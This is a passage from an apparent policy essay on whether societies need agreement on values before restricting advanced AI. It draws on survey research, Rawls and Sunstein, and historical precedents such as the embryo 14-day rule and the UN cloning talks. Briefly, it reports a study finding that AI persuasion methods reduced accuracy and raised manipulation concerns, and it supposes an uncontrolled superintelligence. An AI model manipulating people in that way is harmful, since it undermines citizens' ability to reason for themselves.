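Lawmakers still have to choose even if they doubt the forecasts. A parliament that leaves the law alone is relying on its own forecast that nothing irreversible will happen before it revisits the subject. Zvi Mowshowitz made this point in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, a reply to a physicist who had attacked the modelling behind the scenario. He thought the critique held the forecasts to the standards of a physics model, and answered that people "don't get to punt the decisions" until such a model exists.

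This shows that inaction needs a justification, but there may sometimes be a good one. A parliament could reasonably decide that it is safe to wait for a particular two years. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low. It also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. A legislature that had waited until July would probably have lost little, but it would have had much less reason to assume that waiting another year would be as safe.

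### Whether the world's values are converging

If people's values were already growing more alike, a society could expect agreement without much effort and might even estimate when it would arrive. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, tested whether this was happening. They used the World Values Survey, which has asked the same questions since 1981, and analyzed answers given by 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They converted the answers to 40 questions to a scale from 0 to 1, calculated each country's average, and measured how far apart the averages were in each round of the survey.

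Countries had grown further apart on 27 of the 40 questions. The gaps widened most on questions about personal freedom and obedience. The spread between countries grew by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 61 per cent on euthanasia. When the survey first reached Australia, 39 per cent of people there named obedience as an important quality in a child, compared with 32 per cent in Pakistan. In the latest figures, the shares were 18 per cent in Australia and 49 per cent in Pakistan.

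Across all the questions, the spread grew only slightly, by about 0.004 per round on the scale from 0 to 1. Most of the growth came in the earlier rounds, and the researchers found no significant difference between the 2000s and the 2010s in a fixed group of 33 countries. They caution that other questions might give other results, and that the survey may miss some groups, such as indigenous people.

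Countries can move in the same direction and still grow apart if some move faster, so the divergence is compatible with research that finds shared trends. *Cultures and Persons*, a review of cross-cultural psychology, reports that support for individual freedom and choice rose in almost all the nations sampled. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* draws on 25,422 people in 90 societies and describes a similar loosening of the unwritten rules of daily life. Jackson and Medvedev give the example of Canada and Hong Kong to show how a gap can still widen. Between 2000 and 2020, the average rating of homosexuality as justifiable rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half.

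Nobody can extrapolate a date for worldwide agreement from gaps that have widened or stayed level. This is discouraging for anyone who wants all states to share a conception of the good before they sign a treaty on AI, but it matters less to a national legislature. Jackson and Medvedev found no general trend in disagreement *within* countries, which grew in some and shrank in others. They also found that neighbouring countries had become more alike, so a group of neighbours might agree on more than the whole world could.

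The survey also records what people think when an interviewer asks them, whereas defenders of the values-first view want people to deliberate. Deliberation might bring together opinions that otherwise drift apart.

### Why agreement about health and wealth proves little

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider two observations weak evidence that people would agree about ultimate ends. The first is that nearly everyone values health, wealth and autonomy. The second is that some apparent moral disputes are about facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences.

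Their main reason is that health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, much like Feinberg's welfare interests. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want will both fund hospitals. But they agree only while they need the same means, and with much more powerful technology they would want different things. The first might design lives of uniform bliss with hardly any wishes in them, which the second might consider worse than the lives people have now.

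People also have practical reasons to conform. Those who express unusual moral views risk disapproval and lose chances to trade and cooperate. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention the Mormon Church, which defended polygamy as a religious practice until the US government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against new plural marriages, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. If much of today's agreement came about this way, it may not survive once people depend less on each other.

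Their next reason is more troubling for anyone who wants to wait. Most people have done very little moral reflection. Walkers who set out from the same place in different directions are close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. If reflection works like this, people who spend 30 years thinking about what is good may end up disagreeing more than when they started.

This comparison may be too pessimistic, since walkers choose their directions separately, while people who deliberate together hear each other's arguments. The essay also sets a very demanding test, which is whether people would agree closely enough to bring about a nearly best future. By its account, only a narrow range of outcomes would qualify. A society could fail that test completely and still agree on enough to write a constitution.

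Shallow agreement is still enough for a coalition against extinction, but MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument also supports the weak values-first view. Superintelligence could let people pursue their different ends much further, so agreement about means might stop being enough when the decision is whether to permit building it.

### Three hundred years without an answer

Even if AI companies learned to make AI do what they intend, people would still have to decide how to treat AI systems that might have feelings, what to do about animals, and how to avoid moral mistakes on a very large scale. The essayist Michael Dickens argues that ordinary research won't settle such questions in time if transformative AI arrives within ten years. He says philosophers have made very little progress on comparable problems in 300 years, and he doesn't expect them to do much better in the next ten.

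A rule of thumb gives a similar answer. If a problem has stayed open for 300 years and the next decade is like the earlier ones, the chance of solving it in that decade is about 10 ÷ 310, or 3 per cent. Dickens adds that there are several of these problems and that getting even one wrong could be catastrophic. With five independent problems and an even chance of solving each, the chance of solving all five would also be about 3 per cent.

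Ethics may progress faster in the next decade than in earlier ones, though. Derek Parfit thought that ethics without religion was a very young subject, because few people had worked on it full time, and this gave him hope. Nick Bostrom, in a passage that MacAskill and Moorhouse quote, compares the best philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs and suggests that the human brain may be badly suited to philosophy. If so, better minds, including artificial ones, might get much further.

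Political agreement doesn't require philosophical agreement, and doesn't always follow from it. In less than 300 years, most societies went from permitting slavery to forbidding it, while philosophers went on disagreeing about what makes anything wrong. Dickens gives the reverse example of factory farming, which continues even though he believes moral philosophers have nearly reached a consensus against it. His argument is therefore strong against waiting for a correct theory of ethics, but weaker against Samuel or Leo XIV, who want a public discussion that could change people's priorities without ending in a theory.

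Dickens concludes that a pause in AI development is the best response. He doubts that a pause is achievable, but he doubts the alternatives even more. Wei Dai, another writer on unsolved philosophical problems, also concludes that a pause is the best response.

### A worked example

How much a society loses by waiting depends on how long agreement would take and on what the society would lose by acting without it. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that the risk of an AI catastrophe that ends humanity's future is 2 per cent a year, that a law would cut it to 1 per cent, and that agreement on a conception of the good is 30 years away. The society's chance of surviving those 30 years is about 55 per cent (0.98³⁰) if it waits for agreement before passing the law, and about 74 per cent (0.99³⁰) if it passes the law now.

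Acting without agreement might also damage the future, for example by giving power to the wrong institution for good. Acting now is still the better choice if

expected share of the future's value lost by acting early < 1 − (survival with waiting ÷ survival with action).

In this case the right-hand side is about 26 per cent. The table shows how it changes with the time that agreement takes.

| Years until agreement | Survival with waiting | Survival with action | Largest loss worth accepting |
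|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 97% | 3% |
| 10 | 82% | 90% | 10% |
| 30 | 55% | 74% | 26% |
| 100 | 13% | 37% | 64% |

Someone who expects agreement in three years should therefore wait rather than pass a law that would reduce the future's value by a twentieth, while someone who expects it to take a century should accept that law and even much worse ones. Two people with the same values and fears can disagree about waiting because one expects deliberation to produce agreement sooner.

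The calculation assumes that waiting removes the loss completely. For that to happen, the society would have to reach an agreement after 30 years, the agreement would have to be good, and the society would have to be able to carry it out. If waiting still left a 10 per cent loss, the largest loss worth accepting from early action would rise from 26 to 34 per cent.

MacAskill estimates that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is only 5 to 10 per cent of what it could be. Anyone who agrees with him might think that a badly chosen law could easily destroy a quarter of the future's value. On his view, waiting would prevent only part of the loss, because he expects most of the future's potential to go unrealised in any case and doubts that reflection would lead people to agree.

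A society can also act and deliberate at the same time. Suppose the future is worth 10 points without agreement on the good and 20 points with it. Waiting 30 years for agreement has an expected value of 0.55 × 20, or about 11, which is better than passing the law and never agreeing, at 0.74 × 10, or about 7. But passing the law now and agreeing in 30 years is worth 0.74 × 20, or nearly 15. So anyone who argues for waiting needs a reason to think the law would get in the way of the later agreement.

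The risk may also vary from year to year. If the November forecasts are right, much of the danger could come at once. Suppose instead that the society faces a single 30 per cent risk in 2028, which a law would halve. Its chance of survival is 70 per cent without the law and 85 per cent with it, so the largest loss worth accepting is about 18 per cent. Agreement would come too late whether it took three years or thirty.

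### If the law can't pass

Restraint may also be very hard to achieve. The worked example assumes the law has already passed while agreement on values is still to be reached, which makes the comparison unfair if no legislature will pass the law. The Sanders and Casar bill was unlikely to pass the Congress of the time, according to Fortune. A treaty would need the consent of rival states that each want to win.

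If a campaign for the law has a one in four chance of success, running it raises the chance of surviving the 30 years from 55 to about 59 per cent. Suppose the same people could instead work on public deliberation, and that this would certainly bring agreement ten years sooner, after which the society would pass the same law. The chance of survival would then rise to about 60 per cent. The two efforts are almost equally good, even though the campaign has a 75 per cent chance of achieving nothing.

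Poor odds of success make the law a worse use of a campaigner's time, though not a worse idea, because a law that never passes does no damage. Defenders of the harm-first view therefore need to compare how much a year of effort achieves toward passing the law with how much it achieves toward agreement about the good. Nobody has good figures for this. Success is easier to define for a law, since it needs only a majority for a particular text, whereas no one has explained how a society would know that it had finished agreeing about the good.

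### Rules that outlast the emergency

People in a hurry may write rules that are hard to repeal. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and set many of its new surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made most of them permanent. The officials who use a power usually want to keep it, and later legislators may be afraid to end it.

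Suppose an emergency law puts all advanced AI under one ministry, and would reduce the future's value by 60 per cent if it were never repealed. If the law has a one in two chance of lasting forever, the expected loss is 30 per cent, which is more than the 26 per cent worth accepting in the 30-year example. If the chance is one in three, the expected loss is 20 per cent, and the society should pass the law. Making repeal more likely can therefore matter more than improving the theory of what the law is for.

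This reply is strongest against laws that create new powers. A ban on building something gives fewer people a reason to defend the law later, although the inspectors who enforce it and companies that profit from having no new competitors would be exceptions. An expiry date helps only if legislators are willing to let the law lapse.

### Letting AI help people agree

The estimate of 30 years could also be far too long, because AI might help people deliberate. *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024) describes the best-known experiment. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that fair discussion can produce agreement.

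Small groups of people in Britain wrote down their opinions on a public question. The system then drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and chose the one with the most predicted support. The members criticised this statement, and the system revised it. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

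This was real progress on specific policy questions. But the participants had to support a common statement, which people can do while keeping their own views of what makes a life go well. A preference of 56 per cent is also a modest lead.

In a larger exercise in early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, used an online platform to propose and vote on ideas for their area's future. AI tools from Google's Jigsaw unit helped to summarise the results. More than half of the roughly 4,000 ideas won the support of at least 80 per cent of those who voted on them. The ideas were mostly local and practical, and the participants were volunteers. But the exercise took about a month, which suggests that AI can greatly shorten the search for proposals that people already agree on.

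AI can also change people's minds in ways that have little to do with good reasons. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, tested language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A government or company with such a system could produce agreement quickly, and citizens might find it hard to tell whether it had helped them settle their differences or manipulated them.

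The Forecasting Research Institute found that, in the spring of 2026, 58 per cent of experts expected AI to make people better at difficult decisions over the next 20 years. Only 37 per cent of the American public agreed, and 39 per cent expected people to get worse.

More capable systems might do more than summarise opinions. MacAskill and Moorhouse, of Forethought, expect advanced AI to correct many factual and logical mistakes and to reason about ethics better than any human, but they don't expect everyone to reach the same conclusions. People would start from different values, and might choose AI advisers that shared them, as politicians choose human ones. Many would ignore advice that was very different from what they already believed. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare offering such advice to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest.

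Timing may be a bigger difficulty. Dickens expects AI to become good at AI research before it becomes good at philosophy, because progress in AI research is much easier to measure. If he is right, AI that could build superintelligence would arrive before AI that could help people settle their values. He considers a plan in which developers stop at roughly human-level AI and use it to work on the unsolved questions. Governments or companies would still have to enforce the stop, and they would have to agree on it before the AI had helped anyone agree about what is good.

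## Agreeing on a rule while disagreeing about the reasons

People who want AI developers to stop at some point can have different reasons. A bishop may believe that machines must never surpass humans, a trade unionist may fear for her members' wages, and someone who wants superintelligence may only want more time for safety research. All three could vote for the same law. Whether it would last depends on what they have agreed about, and on whether each of them would still support it after gaining the power to repeal it.

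### Four kinds of agreement

Judges often reach what the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an *incompletely theorized agreement*. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he describes people in legal disputes who agree on a result, and on fairly narrow reasons for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. Three judges may all hold that a landlord has to return a deposit because the lease says so. One may care about economic efficiency, another about fairness and the third about keeping promises, but the judgment doesn't have to mention any of this. Sunstein observes that when people disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular.

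Sunstein's *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007) also applies the term to agreements on abstract phrases, such as "freedom of speech", among people who disagree about much else. Such phrases make it possible to write a constitution, and courts can later work out what they require. Governments that agree to an abstract phrase about AI usually have no court to interpret it, so agreement on a concrete rule matters more.

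The *overlapping consensus* described by the political philosopher John Rawls is more demanding. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) considers a democracy whose citizens hold opposing religious, philosophical and moral doctrines, and will continue to for generations. They have an overlapping consensus if they all support the same political conception of justice, each for reasons found in their own doctrine. In his main example, some citizens support it because their faith leads them to religious toleration, others because they share the liberal ideals of Kant or Mill, and the rest because they think its political values normally outweigh any values that conflict with them.

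A rule about deposits is far too small to be an overlapping consensus, which has to cover a society's basic institutions and its citizens' most important rights. Rawls also requires everyone to have moral reasons for their support. He calls an arrangement that people support only out of self-interest a *modus vivendi*, or bargain. Two hostile states, for example, may keep a treaty for years until one of them can gain by breaking it. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century both thought that rulers had a duty to suppress heresy, so any toleration between them would have ended once either side became dominant. Rawls therefore tests an agreement by asking whether the parties would still support it if the balance of power changed.

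Some bargains would pass this test. Suppose a state assigns 10 points to a world in which nobody builds superintelligence, 30 to being the first to build one that works, and zero to losing the race or to a catastrophe. If it has an even chance of winning and expects a 50 per cent risk of catastrophe, racing is worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 30, or 7.5 points, so it keeps the treaty. If its chance of winning rises to 90 per cent, racing is worth 13.5 and it breaks the treaty. But if it expects an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe, racing is worth at most 6, even when it is certain to win. The treaty would then survive any shift in power, though it might fail if an adviser convinced the government that the risk was much lower.

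Vague wording hides a disagreement without resolving it. A government that wants to ban AI companions and one that wants to subsidise them could both sign up to Andy Burnham's guardrail that AI should be "a force for good, not harm". Signatories have agreed only on the wording if they give opposite answers when asked what the text forbids a particular company to do next week.

| Kind of agreement | Does it fix a concrete action? | Would it survive a shift in power? |
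|---|---|---|
| Incompletely theorized agreement on a rule | Yes | If each party's own reasons still support the rule |
| Overlapping consensus | Partly, since courts and legislatures have to apply the principles | Yes |
| Bargain between interests | Usually | Only while it still pays every party that could break it |
| Vague text | No | The words may, but the strongest party can choose what they mean |

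Governments may sign the same treaty for different reasons, one out of conviction and another because it benefits. A rule can also look more concrete than it is. Rawls calls agreement on principles "worthless" unless people also agree on how to assess evidence of whether someone has complied. States that banned superintelligence without a common test for recognising it would have this problem.

Rawls's argument contradicts the strong values-first view. He thinks free people will always hold conflicting conceptions of the good, and that a state could keep them united around one only by oppression. He also rejects the idea that politicians need a complete doctrine to resolve the conflicts they face. He says that only a few political questions have generally acceptable answers, and that political wisdom consists in finding those few, "and among them the most urgent".

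But waiting for an overlapping consensus on AI might take as long as waiting for agreement on the good. In Rawls's account, people reluctantly accepted toleration after the Reformation because the alternative was endless civil war. Over generations of living under it, they could come to value it for its own sake, partly because most people's beliefs are loose enough to adjust.

### Stix and Maas on AI policy

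In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed using incompletely theorized agreements in AI policy. They wanted researchers who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms, to cooperate with those who worry about much more powerful future systems. They feared that policymakers would treat a divided field as a collection of interest groups, and that governments and companies would fix their approach to AI before researchers settled their differences.

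Stix and Maas set two conditions for agreeing on a rule while disagreeing about the reasons. The theoretical disagreement has to be relatively intractable, meaning that nobody expects to settle it soon or that there isn't enough time to argue it through. Both sides must also share a practical problem that they urgently need to deal with. Stix and Maas acknowledge that they assume both conditions hold when they recommend these agreements for AI, and that others might disagree. Someone who expects AI to take decades to match human experts could deny the urgency, and someone who expects deliberation to work quickly could deny that the disagreement is intractable.

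One of their examples is a law that would restrict technology that lets a government or company secretly steer what people think and do, or force its owners to be open about it. Researchers focused on the present might support the law because they object to surveillance and manipulation. Those focused on the long term might support it because they fear that somebody will one day use the technology to impose one set of values forever.

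Stix and Maas also cite the scientists who opposed ballistic missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s. These scientists maintained broad agreement on concrete policy goals and built links with Soviet colleagues, which helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. But the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002, about a decade after the Soviet Union broke up. Rawls would expect a bargain between rivals to end in this way.

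Stix and Maas see dangers in their own proposal. Because the parties haven't examined their disagreement, they may not know how far their agreement extends, and it may collapse when AI changes. The parties may also agree on a policy too early and miss a better one they would have found through further discussion. Stix and Maas therefore treat these agreements as a stopgap and think deeper debate has to continue.

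Their most serious warning is about agreements on vague principles, such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development." They call such an agreement a "worst-of-both-worlds" result because the parties become less able to discuss their principles openly and still don't get a policy. They recommend keeping agreements tied to actions that somebody can carry out, such as running a certification scheme that requires specified safety tests.

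The two camps in the paper disagree less deeply than a bishop and a successionist would. Researchers in both want AI to be responsible and ethical, and differ mainly about which dangers deserve attention and what anyone can usefully do about them now. Cases in which people disagreed about God, the beginning of human life or the source of human rights help show whether people can share a rule despite a deeper disagreement.

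### The Universal Declaration of Human Rights

After the Second World War, a United Nations commission chaired by Eleanor Roosevelt drafted a declaration of human rights. UNESCO, the UN's new agency for education, science and culture, wanted to establish its philosophical principles first. According to the UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018), the agency's first director, Julian Huxley, believed the world could overcome its divisions only by developing a "world philosophy". In 1947 UNESCO asked intellectuals, politicians, theologians and activists in many countries what human rights should be based on.

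The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain drew the most famous lesson from this project. In his introduction to the replies UNESCO published in 1949, he described a meeting where someone was astonished that supporters of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. They replied that they agreed "on condition that no one asks us why".

In a speech to UNESCO in November 1947, which appears in the Jacques Maritain Center's *The Range of Reason*, Maritain said that people with incompatible views of the world could share convictions about what to do. He still thought the reasons mattered. He was certain that his own justification of human rights was the only sound one, and he expected Christians and rationalists to fight about theirs. But he denied that either side could require the other to accept its justification before they acted together. He also called for "a new humanism"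 and said that this and knowledge of man mattered most in preparing a lasting peace, but he wanted the UN to write its declaration anyway.

UNESCO's survey gives his story little support. The agency sent out between 150 and 170 questionnaires and received about 60 replies. One came from the British art historian Herbert Read, who wrote that rights and freedoms did not seem to him to exist "on the universal scale". When Roosevelt's commission considered UNESCO's report in December 1947, most of its members had apparently never heard of the survey. The commission voted 8 to 4, with one abstention, not to distribute the report to governments or use it in the drafting.

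In *Letters to the Contrary*, Goodale published many more of the survey's papers from the archives, including refusals to take part. Morris Ernst, a founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that the era of general resolutions about liberty was over. Many people on the left thought human rights belonged to the eighteenth century. Goodale finds it implausible that the survey showed human rights to be universal. The survey was the closest thing in this history to an attempt to agree on values first, and the governments wrote their declaration without using it.

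The drafting debates are much better evidence that people can agree on a text by leaving out their reasons. The commission's first article, in the United Nations' *Draft International Declaration of Human Rights* (1948), stated that human beings "are endowed by nature with reason and conscience". Brazil wanted to add that they were created in the image and likeness of God. Time magazine reported that Brazil withdrew this proposal after the Soviet Union, Britain, China and India objected.

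While Brazil's proposal was still under discussion, the Belgian delegate suggested deleting "by nature", because people understood nature in different ways and the words could lead to long philosophical arguments. According to the UN record quoted in the student history project *The Origin of Human Rights*, the Chinese delegate, P. C. Chang, supported the deletion because believers could still find the idea of God in the article's opening, while people with other ideas could also accept the text. The delegates voted 29 to 4, with nine abstentions, to delete the reference to nature, according to Columbia University's *Article 1*. They kept "reason and conscience", so the text still made claims about what human beings are.

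On 10 December 1948 the General Assembly adopted the Declaration by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. The Soviet Union and five of its neighbours and allies abstained, as did South Africa, which was introducing apartheid, and Saudi Arabia, which objected to the right to change one's religion. Some governments would not support the list of rights even though nobody had asked them to give reasons for the rights on it.

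The governments that supported the Declaration had promised very little. In her *Statement to the United Nations' General Assembly* (1948), Roosevelt reminded the delegates that it was neither a treaty nor a statement of legal obligation. When governments tried to turn it into binding law, they disagreed about the relative importance of political freedoms and economic rights. They took until 1966 to finish, and wrote two treaties instead of one. The United States ratified only the treaty on civil and political rights, and China only the one on economic, social and cultural rights.

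The Declaration has survived shifts in power better. Much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule in 1948 and had no vote. Most of those countries had become independent by 1993, when 171 states reaffirmed their commitment to the Declaration in Vienna. That is an impressive increase from its 48 original supporters, but reaffirming a declaration is easier than letting a court enforce it. An AI treaty modelled on it could gather signatures quickly without restricting what any company does.

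### The 14-day limit on embryo research

In 1978 a British woman gave birth to the first child conceived outside the body. The technique also let scientists study living human embryos in a dish. People who believed that a person exists from fertilisation wanted to ban any experiment that destroyed an embryo, while some scientists saw little wrong with using a cluster of cells too small to feel anything. In 1982 the British government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend a policy.

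In its 1984 report, the committee declined to answer directly when life or personhood begins. It thought the answers mixed facts with moral judgements, and asked instead "how it is right to treat the human embryo". It recommended allowing licensed scientists to study embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation, and making research beyond that limit a crime.

The committee justified the 14-day limit by pointing to the primitive streak, a line of cells that appears at around that time and marks the beginning of the body's layout. An embryo can split into identical twins before this stage but normally not afterwards. This is the sort of narrow explanation that Sunstein describes, since people can accept it without agreeing on what gives a human being moral worth. There were other reasonable limits, such as the 17 days suggested by the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists, when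 the nervous system starts to form. The committee thought that "some precise decision must be taken" to calm public anxiety, and an inspector can check a number of days in a laboratory's records.

Many people did not accept the compromise. Three of the committee's 16 members opposed all experiments on human embryos. In 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 to give initial approval to Enoch Powell's bill to stop embryo research, but the bill ran out of parliamentary time. In 1990 a majority willing to accept a middle position outvoted those who regarded the research as killing. The Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow research, and Parliament put the 14-day limit into law, with a penalty of up to ten years in prison.

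The rule restricts embryo research but also permits some of it, which makes it awkward for the weak values-first view. Parliament allowed scientists to destroy embryos, an irreversible act, while the country still disagreed about whether an embryo was a person. Supporters of the research may regard this as proof that a society can sensibly grant such permissions before it agrees on the underlying question. Opponents will say it shows why the permission should have waited.

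The rule clearly meets the test of specifying a concrete action. It also survived several changes of government in Britain, and several other countries adopted the same limit in laws or guidelines. However, for more than 30 years it barely restricted scientists, because nobody could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for close to 14 days. In 2016 teams in New York and Cambridge kept embryos developing for 12 or 13 days and ended the experiments to respect the limit.

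Pressure to change the rule grew soon afterwards. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research took the growing of embryos past 14 days off its list of prohibited work and called for public discussion. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a 28-day limit in 2023, as did Britain's fertility regulator in 2024. Supporters of an extension hope to learn why many pregnancies fail in the third and fourth weeks.

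A rule without an agreed theory is easier to change in such circumstances. Someone who wants 28 days doesn't have to refute an account of the embryo's moral status, because the committee never relied on one. Whether this is an advantage depends on whether 14 days was too strict. A shared theory would also help with cases the committee didn't foresee. Scientists can now use stem cells to grow structures that closely resemble embryos, without an egg or sperm. The 14-day rule doesn't settle how long they may grow these, because there is no fertilisation to count from.

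A cap on the computing power that companies may use to train an AI system would have similar strengths and weaknesses. People who feared extinction, unemployment or monopoly could all vote for it, and inspectors could measure compliance. The cap would be easy to keep as long as no company could afford to reach it. Once a company wanted to exceed it, lawmakers would have to say what the cap was meant to protect. An engineer who achieved the same result with less computing power would present them with the same problem as the artificial embryos.

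### The United Nations talks on human cloning

In 1996 Dolly the sheep became the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, which made it plausible that somebody would try to clone a human. Almost every government opposed this. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning, in which a doctor places a cloned embryo in a woman's womb so that it can become a child. They left out research cloning, in which scientists make an embryo the same way but take it apart within days to obtain stem cells. Governments disagreed about that, so France and Germany planned to ban reproductive cloning first.

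The United States, Spain, Costa Rica and others insisted on banning both reproductive and research cloning. They argued that a treaty against reproductive cloning alone would in effect approve of creating human embryos in order to destroy them. They also doubted that anyone could enforce it, because once laboratories had cloned embryos, a doctor could secretly implant one. Britain, which had recently legalised research cloning, wanted the narrower treaty, as did Belgium and many others.

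| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2003 | Legal Committee votes to postpone the subject for two years | 80 | 79 | 15 |
| February 2005 | Legal Committee approves a declaration instead of a treaty | 71 | 35 | 43 |
| March 2005 | General Assembly adopts the declaration | 84 | 34 | 37 |

All UN members sit on the Legal Committee, so the 2003 vote split the whole organisation almost evenly. The General Assembly shortened the delay to one year, but by late 2004 both sides had given up on a treaty. In 2005 they voted on a non-binding declaration, which calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and the protection of human life.

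A government opposed to research cloning can read this sentence as saying that all cloning is incompatible with human dignity, while a government that allows it can read the sentence as covering only the kinds of cloning that are. The text therefore doesn't specify what governments should do about research cloning, the one point in dispute. Stix and Maas later warned of this problem. Governments didn't even appear to agree. Britain voted against the text and announced that it would make no difference to British research. France and Germany had started the talks together, but France voted against and Germany voted in favour.

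The talks are a serious problem for the idea that people who fear the same outcome can always act on it together. If the supporters of a total ban had preferred the narrow treaty to no treaty, both sides could have gained by signing it. Either they thought it was worse than nothing because it seemed to accept the destruction of embryos, or they held out in the hope of getting everything they wanted. An AI treaty could fail for the same reasons. Some opponents of a race to superintelligence may fear that banning only superintelligence would make every lesser system look acceptable, and others may hold out because they see the ban as their best chance to win something else as well.

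Governments' positions also depended on which party was in power. Spain was a leading sponsor of the total ban in 2002 under a conservative government, but it voted against the declaration after the Socialists won the 2004 election. Its opposition to cloning babies would probably have survived this change, since neither party wanted to allow it. A treaty that banned only the cloning of babies might therefore have passed Rawls's test, but the negotiators never agreed on one.

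The failure did less damage than one might have expected. Dozens of countries prohibit reproductive cloning under their own laws, and nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned child. The laws may have helped, but the difficulty of cloning did too. In other mammals it fails most of the time and often produces sick animals, so few doctors had a reason to try it on people. A company with a promising route to superintelligence would have a much stronger reason to continue.

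### When one breach is enough

The embryo rule and the cloning laws mainly apply to a small number of laboratories and clinics. Most of these depend on licences, public money or publication in reputable journals, which they would lose by breaking the rules. No government saw a military advantage in cloning babies. Many more people could profit from breaking a rule against advanced AI, and some heads of government, including Donald Trump, see superintelligence as a race between nations.

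The world could also discover breaches of these rules and recover from them. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. Governments violate the Universal Declaration every day, and their victims can still cite it against them. But if a company secretly built a superintelligence and lost control of it, there might be no chance to hold anyone responsible or write a better rule.

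Suppose ten developers could each build a banned AI system, and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of doing so. The chance that at least one of them builds it within ten years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. A ban on human cloning with the same rate of compliance would still prevent most of the intended harm, because one breach might produce one child. If one breach of an AI ban could kill everyone, that rate of compliance would make the ban nearly useless. Reducing each developer's chance to 0.1 per cent a year would lower the ten-year risk to about 10 per cent, which many people would still consider far too high.

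Conviction may well lead people to keep the rule when nobody is watching, as defenders of the values-first view could argue, but they don't all need the same conviction. A Catholic engineer who thinks superintelligence would usurp the place of human beings and a secular engineer who fears for her children may both refuse to work on it and report a colleague who does. Inspectors would then have fewer people to watch closely, mainly those who had accepted the ban only because they lost the vote.

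## AI coalitions built on shared objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a coalition whose members agree that nobody should rush to build superintelligence, but need not agree on anything else. Some people have urged them to oppose AI art and robotic weapons too, because "anti-AI" is a simpler message than "anti-superintelligence". In *Keep the Coalition Large*, they answer that this would drive away allies. An illustrator who hates image generators and a general who wants autonomous drones can both fear a superintelligence that nobody controls, but a campaign that also opposed drones would lose the general. Yudkowsky and Soares encourage people to work on other AI problems as long as they keep that work separate from the campaign against superintelligence, since "nothing should be packaged with the survival of humanity".

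Advocates of a ban need a very large coalition because the ban would have to cover many countries, most of which are divided internally. They cite the precedent of East and West, which cooperated against nuclear war while opposing each other on nearly everything else.

The Cold War precedent is weaker than it looks, because the two examples required little of the superpowers. The hotline between Washington and Moscow didn't oblige either side to give up a weapon, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly stopped other countries from getting the bomb. The superpowers went on to build tens of thousands of warheads and didn't agree to destroy a whole class of nuclear missiles until 1987. A ban on superintelligence would immediately require the leading countries to give up something their companies are trying to build.

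A narrow demand also has little to offer people whom AI has already harmed. Megan Garcia's son killed himself after interacting with a chatbot, and she wants Congress to protect children from both chatbots and social media. She told Axios that parents like her won't accept a bad AI law in exchange for a good law on children's safety online (Curi, 2026). A campaign that asked her to set children's safety aside until the world had dealt with superintelligence would probably lose her. It would also struggle to recruit many other people. In research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

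Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that they only need people to oppose extinction, even if those people worry more about their jobs. That opposition may be enough in a referendum, but it isn't enough to make someone volunteer or call a senator.

Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, wants a "key demanding coalition" of political opponents who support each other's demands, she told Nguyen (2026) in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (The Verge). Lawmakers would take more notice of her union's demands on child safety if other unions, churches and some conservatives joined in. Members don't have to care equally about every demand, but a company can satisfy one member separately. Microsoft has already agreed with teachers' unions not to train AI on students' data, and to tell teachers more about how its technology works. The unions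 are still campaigning, but a group with only one demand might have stopped.

### Ninety people in New Orleans

Weingarten helped to draft the most ambitious document of this kind. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, invited about 90 people to a Marriott hotel in New Orleans in January 2026. (The published text gives the dates as 26 to 28 January, though Nguyen puts the meeting early in the month.) The guests, who did not know who else was coming, included church leaders, union officials, people who had drafted Bernie Sanders to run for president, and allies of Donald Trump.

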